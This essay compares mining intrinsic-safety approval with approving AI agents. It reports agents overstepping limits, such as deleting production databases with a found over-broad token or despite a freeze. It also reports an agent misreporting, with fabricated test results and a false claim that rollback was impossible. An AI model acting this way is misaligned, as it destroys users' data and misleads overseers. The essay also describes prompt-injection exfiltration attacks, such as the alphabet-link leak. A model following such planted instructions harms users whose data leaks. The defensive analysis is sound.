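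A good service record does not qualify a component for this exemption. Under the 2023 edition of the international standard, an assessment of semiconductors cannot be based on failure rates. MSHA also refuses the exemption to a resettable switch that cuts the current when it gets hot, because it is not known well enough how long these switches last or how they fail. A manufacturer can still fit one in series with a fuse, but MSHA assumes that the switch has failed as a short circuit and checks whether the fuse is enough by itself.

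Analog Devices notes that intrinsic safety can't depend on software, or on a complicated chip that reads its settings from memory. This rules out even the company's very simple digital potentiometers, because a user might have programmed the memory. An approval for AI agents that copied intrinsic safety strictly therefore couldn't count a gateway as a safeguard.

That would be too strict for agents, since almost everything that could limit an agent is software. MSHA's treatment of the resettable switch is a better model. An assessor could let a company use a gateway, but assume as one of the faults that it passes every call, and then check what still limits the damage. The nearest thing to a protective component might be a password the company never gave the agent, or a prepaid account with a fixed balance.

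### The model as field wiring

An assessor could treat the model the way MSHA treats field wiring. The model is exposed, like a cable on a mine floor, because it reads text from strangers and nobody can guarantee what it will produce in response. Any tool call it can make would count as normal operation, even if the call is mistaken, written by an attacker, or repeated a thousand times. The assessor would count faults only in the parts that enforce the limits, such as a bug in the gateway, a credential that grants more access than the job needs, or a policy that permits the wrong action.

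Some weaknesses in those parts should not count toward the number of assumed faults either. The assessor should assume they have already caused a failure, as with circuit tracks that are too close together. If the agent can read a file containing a password, the assessor should assume it already has the password. If only the prompt forbids an action, the assessor should assume nothing forbids it.

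An approval must assume that the model will request dangerous actions, even though this is pessimistic for a well-behaved model, which may go months without requesting one. How often it does so depends partly on who wrote the text it is given, which the company doesn't control. Under this assumption, the assessor also doesn't have to predict what the model will do.

The shop's refund agent can serve as an example. Suppose the shop can afford to lose 30,000 dollars and copies level ia. With a safety factor of 1.5, the loss must not exceed 20,000 dollars with no faults or one. With two faults the factor is 1.0, so the loss can reach 30,000. The shop has three protections:

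- The gateway stops all refunds when they total 20,000 dollars, until a person has checked them.
- Refunds come from a separate account that holds 20,000 dollars, and only a person can refill it.
- The bank lets no more than 30,000 dollars leave that account in a month.

| Faults assumed | What still limits the loss | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | The gateway's total | $20,000 |
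| The gateway passes every refund | The account's balance | $20,000 |
| The account refills automatically | The gateway's total | $20,000 |
| Both of these | The bank's monthly limit | $30,000 |

The design passes if somebody notices the double failure within the month. If the bank's limit is one of the two faults, the gateway or the balance still holds the loss to 20,000 dollars. Without the bank's limit, the shop would have only the equivalent of ib, because two faults would expose all its money.

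### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

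The hosting company, Railway, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent found an access token (a string that works like a password) on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a delete command. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project or environment, but this one covered everything in the account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but the programming interface, which the agent used, deleted the data immediately. The command also removed the backups from the customer's view.

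In terms of fault analysis, the incident looks like this:

| What happened | How an assessor could treat it |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete a production database | Normal operation |
| It could read a token stored on the computer | Already connected, so not counted |
| The token covered the whole account | One fault |
| The interface deleted the data at once | Normal operation, since it was built to do so |
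| The backups disappeared too | A consequence of the deletion, so not a separate fault |

One countable fault was enough to cause the failure, so the system would not have reached the equivalent of ib. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed, and an assessor could reasonably treat a mistake that the product encourages as normal operation rather than a fault.

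TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, also gave more weight to the surrounding systems than to the model's decision. Crane complained that the backups were on the same volume (storage unit) as the live data. Railway replied that it keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and it recovered the database. Both statements can be true, but a customer who doesn't know about the offsite copies can't plan a recovery around them.

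Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and to the backups. An over-broad token would now do permanent damage only if something else also failed, for example if nobody noticed for two days. This improvement doesn't depend on a better model. Railway also recommends connecting agents through a server with a fixed set of tools, and says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That is true only if the agent has no other way in, and in April the agent used a token it had found to bypass the safer routes.

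### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software builds and runs applications. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* adds that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and that it fabricated data and test results.

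The freeze did not block the command, so an assessor doing fault analysis would have treated it like a half-millimetre gap between two circuit tracks. The assessor would have assumed that the agent could change the database and would have failed the system without applying any fault.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it despite the agent's advice and got the data back. The agent's false report nearly stopped anyone from using a recovery system that worked. If every output of the model counts as normal operation, false reports do too, so staff need a way to check for damage and start a recovery without asking the agent.

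### When two failures have one cause

Level ia covers up to two faults because engineers think a third, unrelated fault at the same time is too unlikely to plan for. This reasoning holds only if the faults are independent.

Suppose two protections each fail with a probability p of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both occur together with probability

p² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

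or once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures come from a cause that disables both protections at once. Writing β for that shared fraction, the probability of losing both is

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about once in ten thousand. The shared cause makes a double failure a hundred times as likely, although neither protection has become any less reliable by itself. Adding another protection hardly helps if the same cause disables that one too. Three independent protections would all fail once in a billion, but with the shared cause the figure stays at about one in ten thousand.

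A tenth is an invented figure, but even a shared fraction of one in a thousand would double the chance of losing both protections.

Makers of intrinsically safe equipment deal with this through construction. If safety depends on a connector, level ia requires at least three independent contacts in parallel, and ib requires two. If a user could pull the connector out at an angle, it must have a contact at or near each end, presumably because a tilted plug loses one end first. The circuit must also stay safe when the whole connector comes out, since that breaks all the contacts at once. MSHA has a similar rule for the pair of diodes that can make a coil safe. The manufacturer must attach them so that one break cannot disconnect both and leave the coil in the circuit.

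For agents, the most likely shared cause of failure is probably a credential. In the refund example, if one administrator's password can change the gateway, the account and the bank's limit, anyone who steals it can remove all three protections, and the shop no longer has even the equivalent of ib. At PocketOS, one token gave access to both the live data and the backups. A company that uses the same model as both the agent and its reviewer has a similar problem, because a text that fools one may well fool the other.

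A simple setup mistake can have the same effect. Fortune (2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to update a website. A small error in setting up a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish real systems from ones that were safe to delete. It then destroyed the live site's network, its services and a database with years of course data. The cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, helped Grigorev restore the data. Because the three losses had one cause, an assessor would count them as a single fault and would still have another fault to apply.

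An assessor can look for shared causes of failure by listing, for each pair of protections, every person, password and piece of software that could disable both. This is slow but feasible, and it would have found the token at PocketOS.

### Faults that someone chooses

Fault analysis already allows for attackers to some extent, because the assessor puts the faults where they do the most damage. A circuit that passes at level ia would stay safe even if a saboteur broke any two of its ordinary components. But the limit is two because a third failure is improbable, and a saboteur who can cause two failures can often cause a third. The assessor also keeps each fault fixed throughout a scenario, as Analog Devices explains, so a broken resistor stays broken. An attacker, however, could widen a permission, use it and restore it before anyone looked.

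Failure rates for random calls also understate the risk from an attacker. Suppose a gateway wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the dangerous calls it might receive, and a separate check behind it does the same. If the calls arrive at random and the mistakes are unrelated, one in a million gets through both. But an attacker who can see which check refused a call can work on them separately. Getting past the gateway takes about a thousand attempts on average. If the attacker can then vary another part of the call to get past the second check, that takes about a thousand more. The attacker therefore needs about 2,000 attempts instead of a million, and a call that works will probably keep working until somebody fixes the mistake.

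The search may not need a human attacker, since capable models have escaped weak simulated sandboxes in tests. An agent that keeps trying other routes after a refusal is also searching, even if its only goal is to finish its task.

A company can make the search harder by not revealing which check caused a refusal, so that the attacker can't solve the two parts separately. If the gateway locks the agent out after 20 refusals, the chance of getting past it in 20 random attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 per cent. Neither measure works against an attacker who has a copy of the gateway and its policy and can practise on them unnoticed. The assessor should assume that such an attacker has already found any mistake in the policy.

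## Connecting parts that were approved separately

Fault analysis is simplest when one assessor can examine the whole circuit. But a factory may buy its barrier from one company and its pressure sensor from another, then switch to a third company's sensor when the old model is discontinued. If an approval covers only the exact combination the assessor examined, each replacement needs a new evaluation, and covering every pairing of twenty barrier models with thirty sensor models would take 600 evaluations.

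Calder, Snyder and Burr (2018) explain in *Intrinsically Safe Systems* that MSHA approved mining systems this way, and that American standards outside mining used the same approach in the 1960s. Engineers outside mining found these approvals hard to maintain as parts changed, so they introduced the *entity concept*. A testing authority assesses each device separately and states its *entity parameters*, a short list of maximum electrical values. An installer can then match two devices by comparing their lists, and the twenty barriers and thirty sensors need only 50 assessments.

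### Five checks

For a barrier, the authority applies two faults and finds the highest voltage, current and power that could reach the output. It then uses the ignition curves or tables to find how much capacitance and inductance an installer may connect to that output. For a sensor, the manufacturer states the voltage, current and power it can accept. The authority assesses the sensor at those values, again with two faults, and works out how much capacitance and inductance the sensor adds to the circuit.

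This example uses the 28-volt, 300-ohm barrier. The sensor's values and the barrier's inductance limit in the table below are invented.

| Quantity | Barrier | Sensor | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Supplies at most 28 V | Accepts 30 V | 28 is no more than 30 |
| Current | Supplies at most 93 mA | Accepts 100 mA | 93 is no more than 100 |
| Power | Supplies at most 0.65 W | Accepts 0.75 W | 0.65 is no more than 0.75 |
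| Capacitance | Allows 83 nF | Adds 5 nF | 5 plus the cable is no more than 83 |
| Inductance | Allows 3 mH | Adds 0.1 mH | 0.1 plus the cable is no more than 3 |

The checks on voltage, current and power keep the sensor within the conditions its assessor assumed. The checks on capacitance and inductance cover energy stored beyond the barrier, which the barrier can't limit. If the pair passes all five checks, nobody has to test the two devices together, regardless of who made them or what the sensor measures.

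This is stricter than MSHA's requirement that the whole system survive two faults, because each device has to survive two by itself, which makes four for the pair. Calder and colleagues note that a manufacturer sometimes has to adjust a design to pass.

An installer can swap whole devices in this way, but not the components inside them. FM Approvals requires repairable equipment to carry a label warning that substituting components may impair intrinsic safety. A technician who fitted a different resistor could change the device's actual parameters without changing the ones listed on its label.

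### How long the cable can be

A cable has two conductors with insulation between them, so it acts as a capacitor, and every metre adds to the total. The 83 nanofarads in the example come from the international standard, in the edition published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, for 28 volts and the group of gases that includes hydrogen. If the installer doesn't know the cable's capacitance, American practice is to assume 60 picofarads per foot, or about 0.2 nanofarads per metre. The longest permitted cable is then

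(83 − 5) / 0.2 = 390 metres.

The usual assumption for inductance is 0.2 microhenries per foot, or about 0.00066 millihenries per metre. The inductance check would therefore allow

(3 − 0.1) / 0.00066 ≈ 4,400 metres,

and the installer has to use the shorter length.

The 83 nanofarads already include the safety factor. The standard's table gives the same 83 nanofarads for 42 volts with no safety factor, and 42 volts is 1.5 times 28. For 28 volts with no safety factor, the table gives 272 nanofarads, so the cable would have to be more than 1,300 metres long to reach that limit.

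An installer who needs a longer cable can choose a barrier with a lower voltage. At 24 volts the table allows 125 nanofarads, enough for 600 metres. The type of gas affects the limit even more. In a methane mine, the limit at 28 volts is 3,760 nanofarads, so the capacitance check would permit nearly 19 kilometres.

### Simple apparatus, and sources that need a new assessment

Some parts don't need a certificate. A plain switch neither stores nor generates energy, so it adds nothing to the totals. The international standard classes it as *simple apparatus*, meaning a part of simple construction with well-defined electrical parameters that is compatible with the circuit's intrinsic safety. Someone still has to check that compatibility. For example, a small resistor could receive the barrier's full 0.65 watts and get dangerously hot, but the standard requires no heat assessment for a mechanical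 switch.

The five checks are not enough when several sources feed one circuit. If an installer connects two of the 28-volt barriers in series, the wires could carry 56 volts. The standard's table stops at 55 volts, where it allows only 16.5 nanofarads of capacitance, enough for less than 60 metres of cable to the same sensor. In parallel, the two barriers could supply 187 milliamperes, and a coil would store four times as much energy as with one barrier. Each barrier would still be within its own certificate, because the certificate covers only what that barrier supplies by itself, so an assessor has to analyse the combined circuit.

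The power a source can deliver also depends on how it limits its current. With a resistor, the voltage falls as the current rises, which is why the barrier can deliver only 0.65 watts. A supply that limits its current electronically, as the failed Australian supplies did, might hold 28 volts up to 93 milliamperes and deliver 2.6 watts. Engineers call this a non-linear source. Its certificate can state that power, so matching it to one device is still easy. But if it shares a circuit with another source, the assessor has to combine both sources' full voltage-current curves, because the maximum values don't show what voltage each source supplies at lower currents. The 2023 edition of the standard includes limit curves for such sources, but only for two groups of industrial gases and not for methane mines.

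### Three permissions that are dangerous together

AI agents also use parts from different makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools to agents, lets a company combine one supplier's email tool with another's customer database. The combination may be unsafe even if the tools connect correctly.

Suppose a shop gives its agent three tools, and an assessor has found each one acceptable by itself. One reads incoming email, one looks up customer records, and one sends email. An attacker emails the shop a message telling the agent to look up the shop's best customers and send their details to an outside address. The agent reads the message with the first tool, looks up the customers with the second, and sends their details with the third.

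Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. He named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send them the private data. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

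Risk grades for individual tools don't capture this danger. A barrier affects a sensor only through the wires between them, and five numbers describe the worst it can do. But any two tools connected to the same model can affect each other, because the model can copy text from anything it reads into anything it sends.

Willison thought MCP made the problem worse by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. When researchers found this kind of leak in a single company's product, the company could usually close the outward channel. When a user combines the tools, nobody is in a position to do that. Even a single tool can have all three properties. GitHub's MCP tool could read public issues written by an attacker, read private repositories, and publish changes where the attacker could see them.

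Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's own examples show how a developer might restrict the missing property without removing it entirely.

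| Agent | Properties it has | How the developer restricts the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Untrusted input and private data | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it made up |
| Web research assistant | Untrusted input and external communication | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins |
| Internal coding agent | Sensitive systems and the power to change them | Software filters what the agent reads according to who wrote it |

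The order of events also matters. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and later open internal systems in the same session, provided that it loses its ability to communicate when it opens them. Blocking web pages at that point would not be enough, because any planted instruction the agent had already read would still be in its memory.

Willison liked the rule, but he soon objected, in an addition to his *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, a planted instruction could make an agent delete everyone's posts from a public forum it was tidying. Meta could answer that the forum counts as a sensitive system, but then the rule depends on somebody recognising in advance what is sensitive, a kind of judgement that an installer doesn't need when adding up capacitances.

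For an agent that needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval, and warns that users may approve actions blindly. Later evidence suggests this is a serious weakness. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* reports an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, auto mode, which it said would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands.

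Auto mode also did well against prompt injection. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attack attempts based on 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models. This weakens the claim that the three properties are always lethal together. But it is still a behavioural test. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 72 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 4 per cent. Willison suggested an attack that might get through, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download needed files using a second, malicious package.

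OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, instead uses fixed rules to restrict ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. OpenAI accepts that planted instructions may still affect the answers. This is closer to what a barrier does, though OpenAI says it makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful.

### Chains of harmless calls

Removing the outward channel is difficult because tools that seem only to read data can also send it. To fetch a web page, an agent has to send the page's address to a server, and the address can contain stolen text.

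Anthropic had anticipated this in Claude's tool for fetching pages. The tool blocked addresses the model had composed itself, but allowed addresses from the user, from a search, or from links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul exploited this in 2026 with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. The site had instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links, supposedly to log in. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of pages Claude visited. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

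Each visit was to a permitted page and revealed almost nothing. A choice among 26 links carries

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits

of information, so a cap of 20 visits would have limited the leak to about 94 bits. That sounds tiny, but it is enough to spell out 20 letters. The cap would bound the quantity of information without bounding its value, the same difficulty that a cap on emails has.

A gateway can stop such a chain only if it has a record of what the agent has already read and done. Separate gateways that each keep their own record can miss it. Zheng and colleagues wrote seven multi-step workflows for their IntentCap system, each containing a violation. When they split the record of earlier steps among independent checkers, the checkers accepted five of the seven. This shows that checks that work individually may not work together, though seven handmade cases can't show how common the problem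 is.

### Delegation between agents

An agent may also pass part of its job to another agent. The obvious precaution is to let the first agent hand over only permissions it has. IntentCap applies this rule, gives each subtask less authority than the agent that created it, and sets a budget for each permission.

An agent can safely divide a numerical budget among helpers, much as the capacitance allowance is divided between the sensor and the cable. If the agent may issue 200 refunds, it can give 80 to one helper and 50 to another and keep 70, but the gateway must subtract those 130 from the agent's own budget. Permission to read a database is different, because an agent can give it to ten helpers and still have all of it.

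Even a strict rule about handing over permissions doesn't prevent dangerous combinations. Suppose one agent reads web pages, a second looks up customer records and a third sends email. Each has only one of Meta's three properties, so each passes the Rule of Two. But if the first sends its output to the second, and the second to the third, an instruction planted in a web page can make the third agent email out customer data. The assessor has to apply the Rule of Two to the whole group of agents that can exchange messages, just as an electrical assessor considers together all the barriers that feed the same circuit.

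The rule would forbid many useful systems if applied that strictly. A company that wanted its agents to cooperate would need a way to pass some information between them and block the rest.

### Putting the limits into programming-language types

The most promising answer is to control where information may go, as well as which tools an agent has. CaMeL and IntentCap do this by tracking the source of each value. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that instead checks the agent's code before it runs. The agent writes a short program in Scala rather than calling tools directly, and a compiler (ordinary software that translates and checks code) rejects any program that breaks the rules.

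"Capability" has another meaning here: an object in the program that gives access to something, such as a file or the network, and that the agent's code can't forge. The compiler gives every piece of code a *type*, which describes what kind of thing it is. In TACIT, the type also lists the capabilities the code can use. Code that writes to a report file has that file in its type. If a larger function uses this code and also contacts a website, the function's type lists both the file and the network access. Code with an empty list is *pure*, which means it can calculate a result but can't write, send or change anything outside itself.

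TACIT combines these types with a wrapper for secret data:

1. The agent's program opens a secret file and receives the contents inside the wrapper.
2. The program can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure. It could count the words, for example, but the compiler would reject a function that also tried to write them to an ordinary file.
3. The result stays inside a wrapper, so the same restriction applies to the next step.
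4. If the program prints the result, the user sees the text, but the model running the agent sees only asterisks.

The agent can still have secret text summarised by a separate trusted model, which has no tools and returns the summary wrapped. The model running the agent never sees the secret, so it can't leak it through its choice of which links to follow. Odersky and colleagues assume that the model running the agent may be cooperating fully with an attacker.

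A program's list of capabilities is the nearest equivalent to entity parameters. An installer adds the sensor's capacitance to the cable's, and the compiler merges the capability lists of two pieces of code. In both cases, a short description of each part is enough to check the combination. Access to a folder can also be temporary, in which case the compiler rejects code that tries to keep it for later use.

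Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of passwords, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials, and added 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets.

| Model | Trials that leaked a secret, without the wrapper | With the wrapper | Ordinary tasks completed, without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
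|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 131 | 0 | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 of 131 | 0 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

The planted instructions never worked on Claude, even without the wrapper, so those 120 trials reveal little about what the types added for that model. The 11 requests for secrets are more informative, because without the wrapper MiniMax complied with eight and Claude with two. The large gain in completed tasks for Claude may be an artefact, since without the wrapper it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

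Writing programs did not make agents noticeably worse at other work. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software faults, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. The compiler rejected at most 8 per cent of the customer service programs, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts.

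A comparison with CaMeL on AgentDojo gave more mixed results. Each system let through one attack in 1,926, far fewer than CaMeL allowed in the tests by PACE's developers, though those tests used different models. The share of tasks completed varied widely.

| AgentDojo tasks | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
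| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Team messaging | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which is generous to TACIT on the office tasks with o4-mini, where its completion rate was 28 points lower than CaMeL's. CaMeL did very badly on the travel tasks with Gemini. The CaMeL figures come from its developers' paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap, whichever system did better.

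### What the types leave out

The types control access and the flow of information, but they don't ensure that the agent does its job correctly. A program with permission to issue refunds can compile even if it refunds the wrong customer. TACIT's one failure on AgentDojo also involved a permitted flow. An attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, which Odersky and colleagues reasonably blame on the benchmark's scoring.

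Some leaks don't pass through anything the compiler tracks. A program could run slowly if a secret begins with one letter and quickly if it begins with another, so an observer who timed it would learn something about the secret. If the agent starts an outside program, the type system can't track what that program does, and the protection depends on which commands are permitted. Odersky and colleagues recommend also running TACIT inside a sandbox.

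The guarantee also depends on people writing the software correctly. The compiler's tracking feature is still experimental. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed to show that the restricted language they give to agents has the properties claimed for it. The reusable part of TACIT's library is about 1,000 lines long, which is short enough for an assessor to read, but programmers can mark other modules as safe on their own judgement.

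In principle, the types extend to delegation, because an agent can give a helper some of its capabilities and the compiler will reject any code that needs more. Odersky and colleagues haven't yet tested this with several agents.

Connecting agents that were approved separately would be harder still between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that interactions between organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. One company can label its customer list secret and make its own agents respect the label, but the label has no effect once the list reaches a supplier's agent that doesn't use such labels. Makers of barriers and sensors can rely on each other's certificates because they all measure voltage in the same way. Companies would first have to agree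 on which information is secret, who may receive it, and how to check that the other side's software enforces those rules.

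## Where approved equipment may be used and what ends an approval

A barrier's certificate is valid only around the gases it lists, and only while the barrier matches the design the assessor examined. An approval for an AI agent would need similar conditions, but it is less obvious what counts as a software agent's location, or whether an agent with a new model is still the approved agent.

### Gas groups and zones

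Some gases ignite more easily than others, so the standards sort them into groups. The capacitance limit at 28 volts is about 45 times higher in a methane mine than around hydrogen, so a circuit that is safe in the mine could cause an explosion in a hydrogen plant.

American surface plants classify flammable gases into lettered groups, and methane belongs to Group D. But MSHA warns that a mine approval does not mean equipment is safe in a Group D plant, because other gases in the group ignite more easily than methane. Similarly, MSHA approves equipment for use around coal dust, but other dusts may conduct electricity better or ignite at a lower temperature.

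A *zone* classifies an area by how often people expect an explosive atmosphere there. Calder and colleagues give typical figures.

| Area | Hours a year with an explosive atmosphere | Some of the protection allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | Over 1,000 | Intrinsic safety that survives two faults |
| Zone 1 | 100 to 1,000 | Intrinsic safety that survives one fault, explosion-proof enclosures |
| Zone 2 | 10 to 100 | Equipment that does not spark in normal use |
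| Unclassified | Under 10 | Ordinary equipment |

No standard or regulation has ever included these hours, though Calder and colleagues say experts would find them fairly representative. Classifying a real area is somewhat subjective because it is hard to estimate how often gas will collect there.

The grading makes sense because an explosion needs gas and a spark at the same time. Suppose a device in Zone 0 can produce a dangerous spark during one hour in 100,000, and a device in Zone 2 during one hour in 1,000. If gas is present for 1,000 hours a year around the first device and 10 around the second, gas and a possible spark would coincide for a hundredth of an hour a year at each. This assumes that the gas and the fault are unrelated, which would not be true if a roof fall released gas and damaged a cable.

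US coal mines have only two areas for electrical equipment, one where it needs MSHA approval and one where it doesn't. Miners drive parallel tunnels into the seam and join them with cross-cuts, closing off the older cross-cuts so that fresh air travels as far as the last open one before it reaches the coal face. Equipment needs approval in that cross-cut, anywhere between it and the face, and in the air returning from the face, but not in the fresh air further back. The boundary moves forward as the miners do.

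Protection varies widely within the gassy area. Calder and colleagues report that intrinsic safety with two faults is several orders of magnitude less likely to fail than an explosion-proof enclosure, yet MSHA accepts both. MSHA also allows vented steel battery boxes, some weighing over 2,000 kilograms. Methane can enter these boxes freely, and a loose terminal inside could ignite it.

### Surveying instruments without a certificate

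Mine surveyors once used mechanical transits and steel tapes, which have no electrical parts. When the transits were no longer available, surveyors needed electronic total stations, battery-powered instruments that measure angles and distances. These had no certified explosion protection, so mine operators petitioned MSHA for permission to use them near the coal face. Calder and colleagues say the argument lasted many years, until a judge's decision in April 2013 forced MSHA to settle it.

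The operators presented no certified test data. They argued that the instruments did not spark or get hot in normal use, and that miners' safety depended on surveying. MSHA let certain mines use the instruments on several conditions, including that no mining took place during use and that someone continuously monitored the methane.

Later petitions contain more detailed conditions. MSHA (2020) describes a request to use total stations and similar equipment at the Longview Mine in West Virginia. The operator named particular models and proposed a minimum protection rating of IP 66, which means dust-tight and able to withstand strong jets of water. Under the terms in MSHA's (2024) notice, the agency inspects the equipment before its first use. If methane reaches 1.0 per cent, the surveyors must switch the instrument off immediately and take it out of the area. Another operator's petition, on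 MSHA's website, adds a servicing logbook.

Methane explodes only above about 5 per cent in air (the modern figure, slightly lower than Thornton's), so the surveyors have a safety factor of about five. But this margin is in the gas concentration rather than the circuit, and it depends on people with working detectors noticing the gas in time.

MSHA has since proposed to let coal mines use these instruments without a petition. According to PolicyRisk's *Mine Surveying Goes Electronic, With Paperwork Along for the Ride*, surveyors would have to carry two methane detectors to reduce the chance of missing gas. MSHA estimated that monitoring would take 125,488 hours over ten years and cost $8.28 million, slightly more than the $8.01 million that operators would save on petitions and lawsuits. If the instruments were certified, the manufacturer would do most of the safety work once for each model,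 instead of surveyors doing it on every visit.

A company could let an unapproved agent work under similar conditions, with someone watching it and a rule for when to stop it. But methane levels usually rise through the safe range before reaching the explosive one, which gives the surveyor time to react. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, with no warning comparable to a rising gas reading.

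### From application to approval plate

Suppose a company wants to sell a remote control for mining machines. It sends MSHA its drawings and a sample. If it seals the circuit in resin, it also sends an unsealed sample so that the investigator can see the parts. The investigator compares the sample with the drawings, looks for the worst combinations of faults, and arranges any tests. If something is wrong, MSHA writes to the company, which has three months to correct it.

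An independent laboratory can do the testing and evaluation, but MSHA reviews the results and makes the decision. A certificate from another authority is not enough by itself. As an exception, MSHA may accept simple shunt-diode barriers without testing them itself if a recognised laboratory's report shows that they meet MSHA's criteria.

The company then attaches an approval plate to the product. Using the plate obliges the company to keep building the product to the approved requirements, according to MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024).

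How much the company can change later depends on how it prepared its drawings. If it submits its ordinary manufacturing drawings, it may have to keep using a particular make of capacitor unnecessarily. MSHA recommends special drawings that give only the maximum capacitance, the minimum voltage rating and the general type, since a smaller capacitor from another supplier would be no more dangerous. But protective components, such as the resistor that limits the current, always need a detailed specification.

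For other changes, the company has to go back to MSHA. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Changes after approval or certification*, MSHA requires testing if a change might reduce safety, and then issues a formal extension of the approval. It may handle revised drawings informally if they don't change a product's explosion-proof features. The rules for telephones and signalling devices, in eCFR's *Instructions for handling future changes in design*, require the manufacturer to get MSHA's authorisation before making any design change.

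MSHA has limited means of catching a manufacturer that changes an approved product without asking. According to its guide, an intrinsic safety approval lasts for the life of the product, but the regulations do not allow MSHA to audit factories after granting one. This is one reason it wants such detailed drawings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a post-approval audit, but in a separate part that covers products such as battery assemblies.

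Calder and colleagues contrast this with the quarterly factory audits done by the private laboratories that certify equipment for American industry. MSHA's inspectors instead examine equipment in mines and repair shops, and its engineers make random checks in mine warehouses. MSHA may therefore find a badly built unit only after it has reached a mine, but it can also find damage and poor repairs that a factory audit would miss.

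### Delays and the 2024 rule

Congress passed a mine safety act in 2006 that required mines to have new emergency equipment. Calder and colleagues recall that people in the industry soon blamed MSHA's separate criteria for delays and shortages. A manufacturer that already had a product certified to the international standard might have to design a second version for US coal mines and make it in small numbers at a higher cost. According to MSHA's guide, some applicants added to the backlog by sending in unfinished designs to get a place in the queue.

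In December 2024, MSHA agreed to accept eight American consensus standards as an alternative to its own criteria. It had proposed 14, including six from the IEC, and intended to make them compulsory after 12 months. It dropped the IEC's six after UL, an American testing company, objected that they left out US safety requirements and allowed less robust wiring. The remaining eight are based on IEC standards with American additions, and cover level ia intrinsic safety for mines. Manufacturers can choose between these standards and MSHA's criteria, and choose again whenever they modify a product.

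MSHA expects the change to bring new technology into mines more quickly and cheaply. Consol Energy, a mining company, replied that the change did not address the long delays in the approval process. The National Mining Association and the manufacturer Matrix asked for decisions on product changes within 30 days, but MSHA did not change its process. The rule should therefore help companies whose products already meet the standards but do little to shorten the wait for approval. It also excludes telephones, cap lamps and portable methane detectors, which are covered by other parts of the regulations.

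### Why protection needs checking

An approval describes a device as the assessor found it, and parts wear out or break. Calder and colleagues give a relation for the probability that a protection has failed:

P ∝ 1 − e^(−λt),

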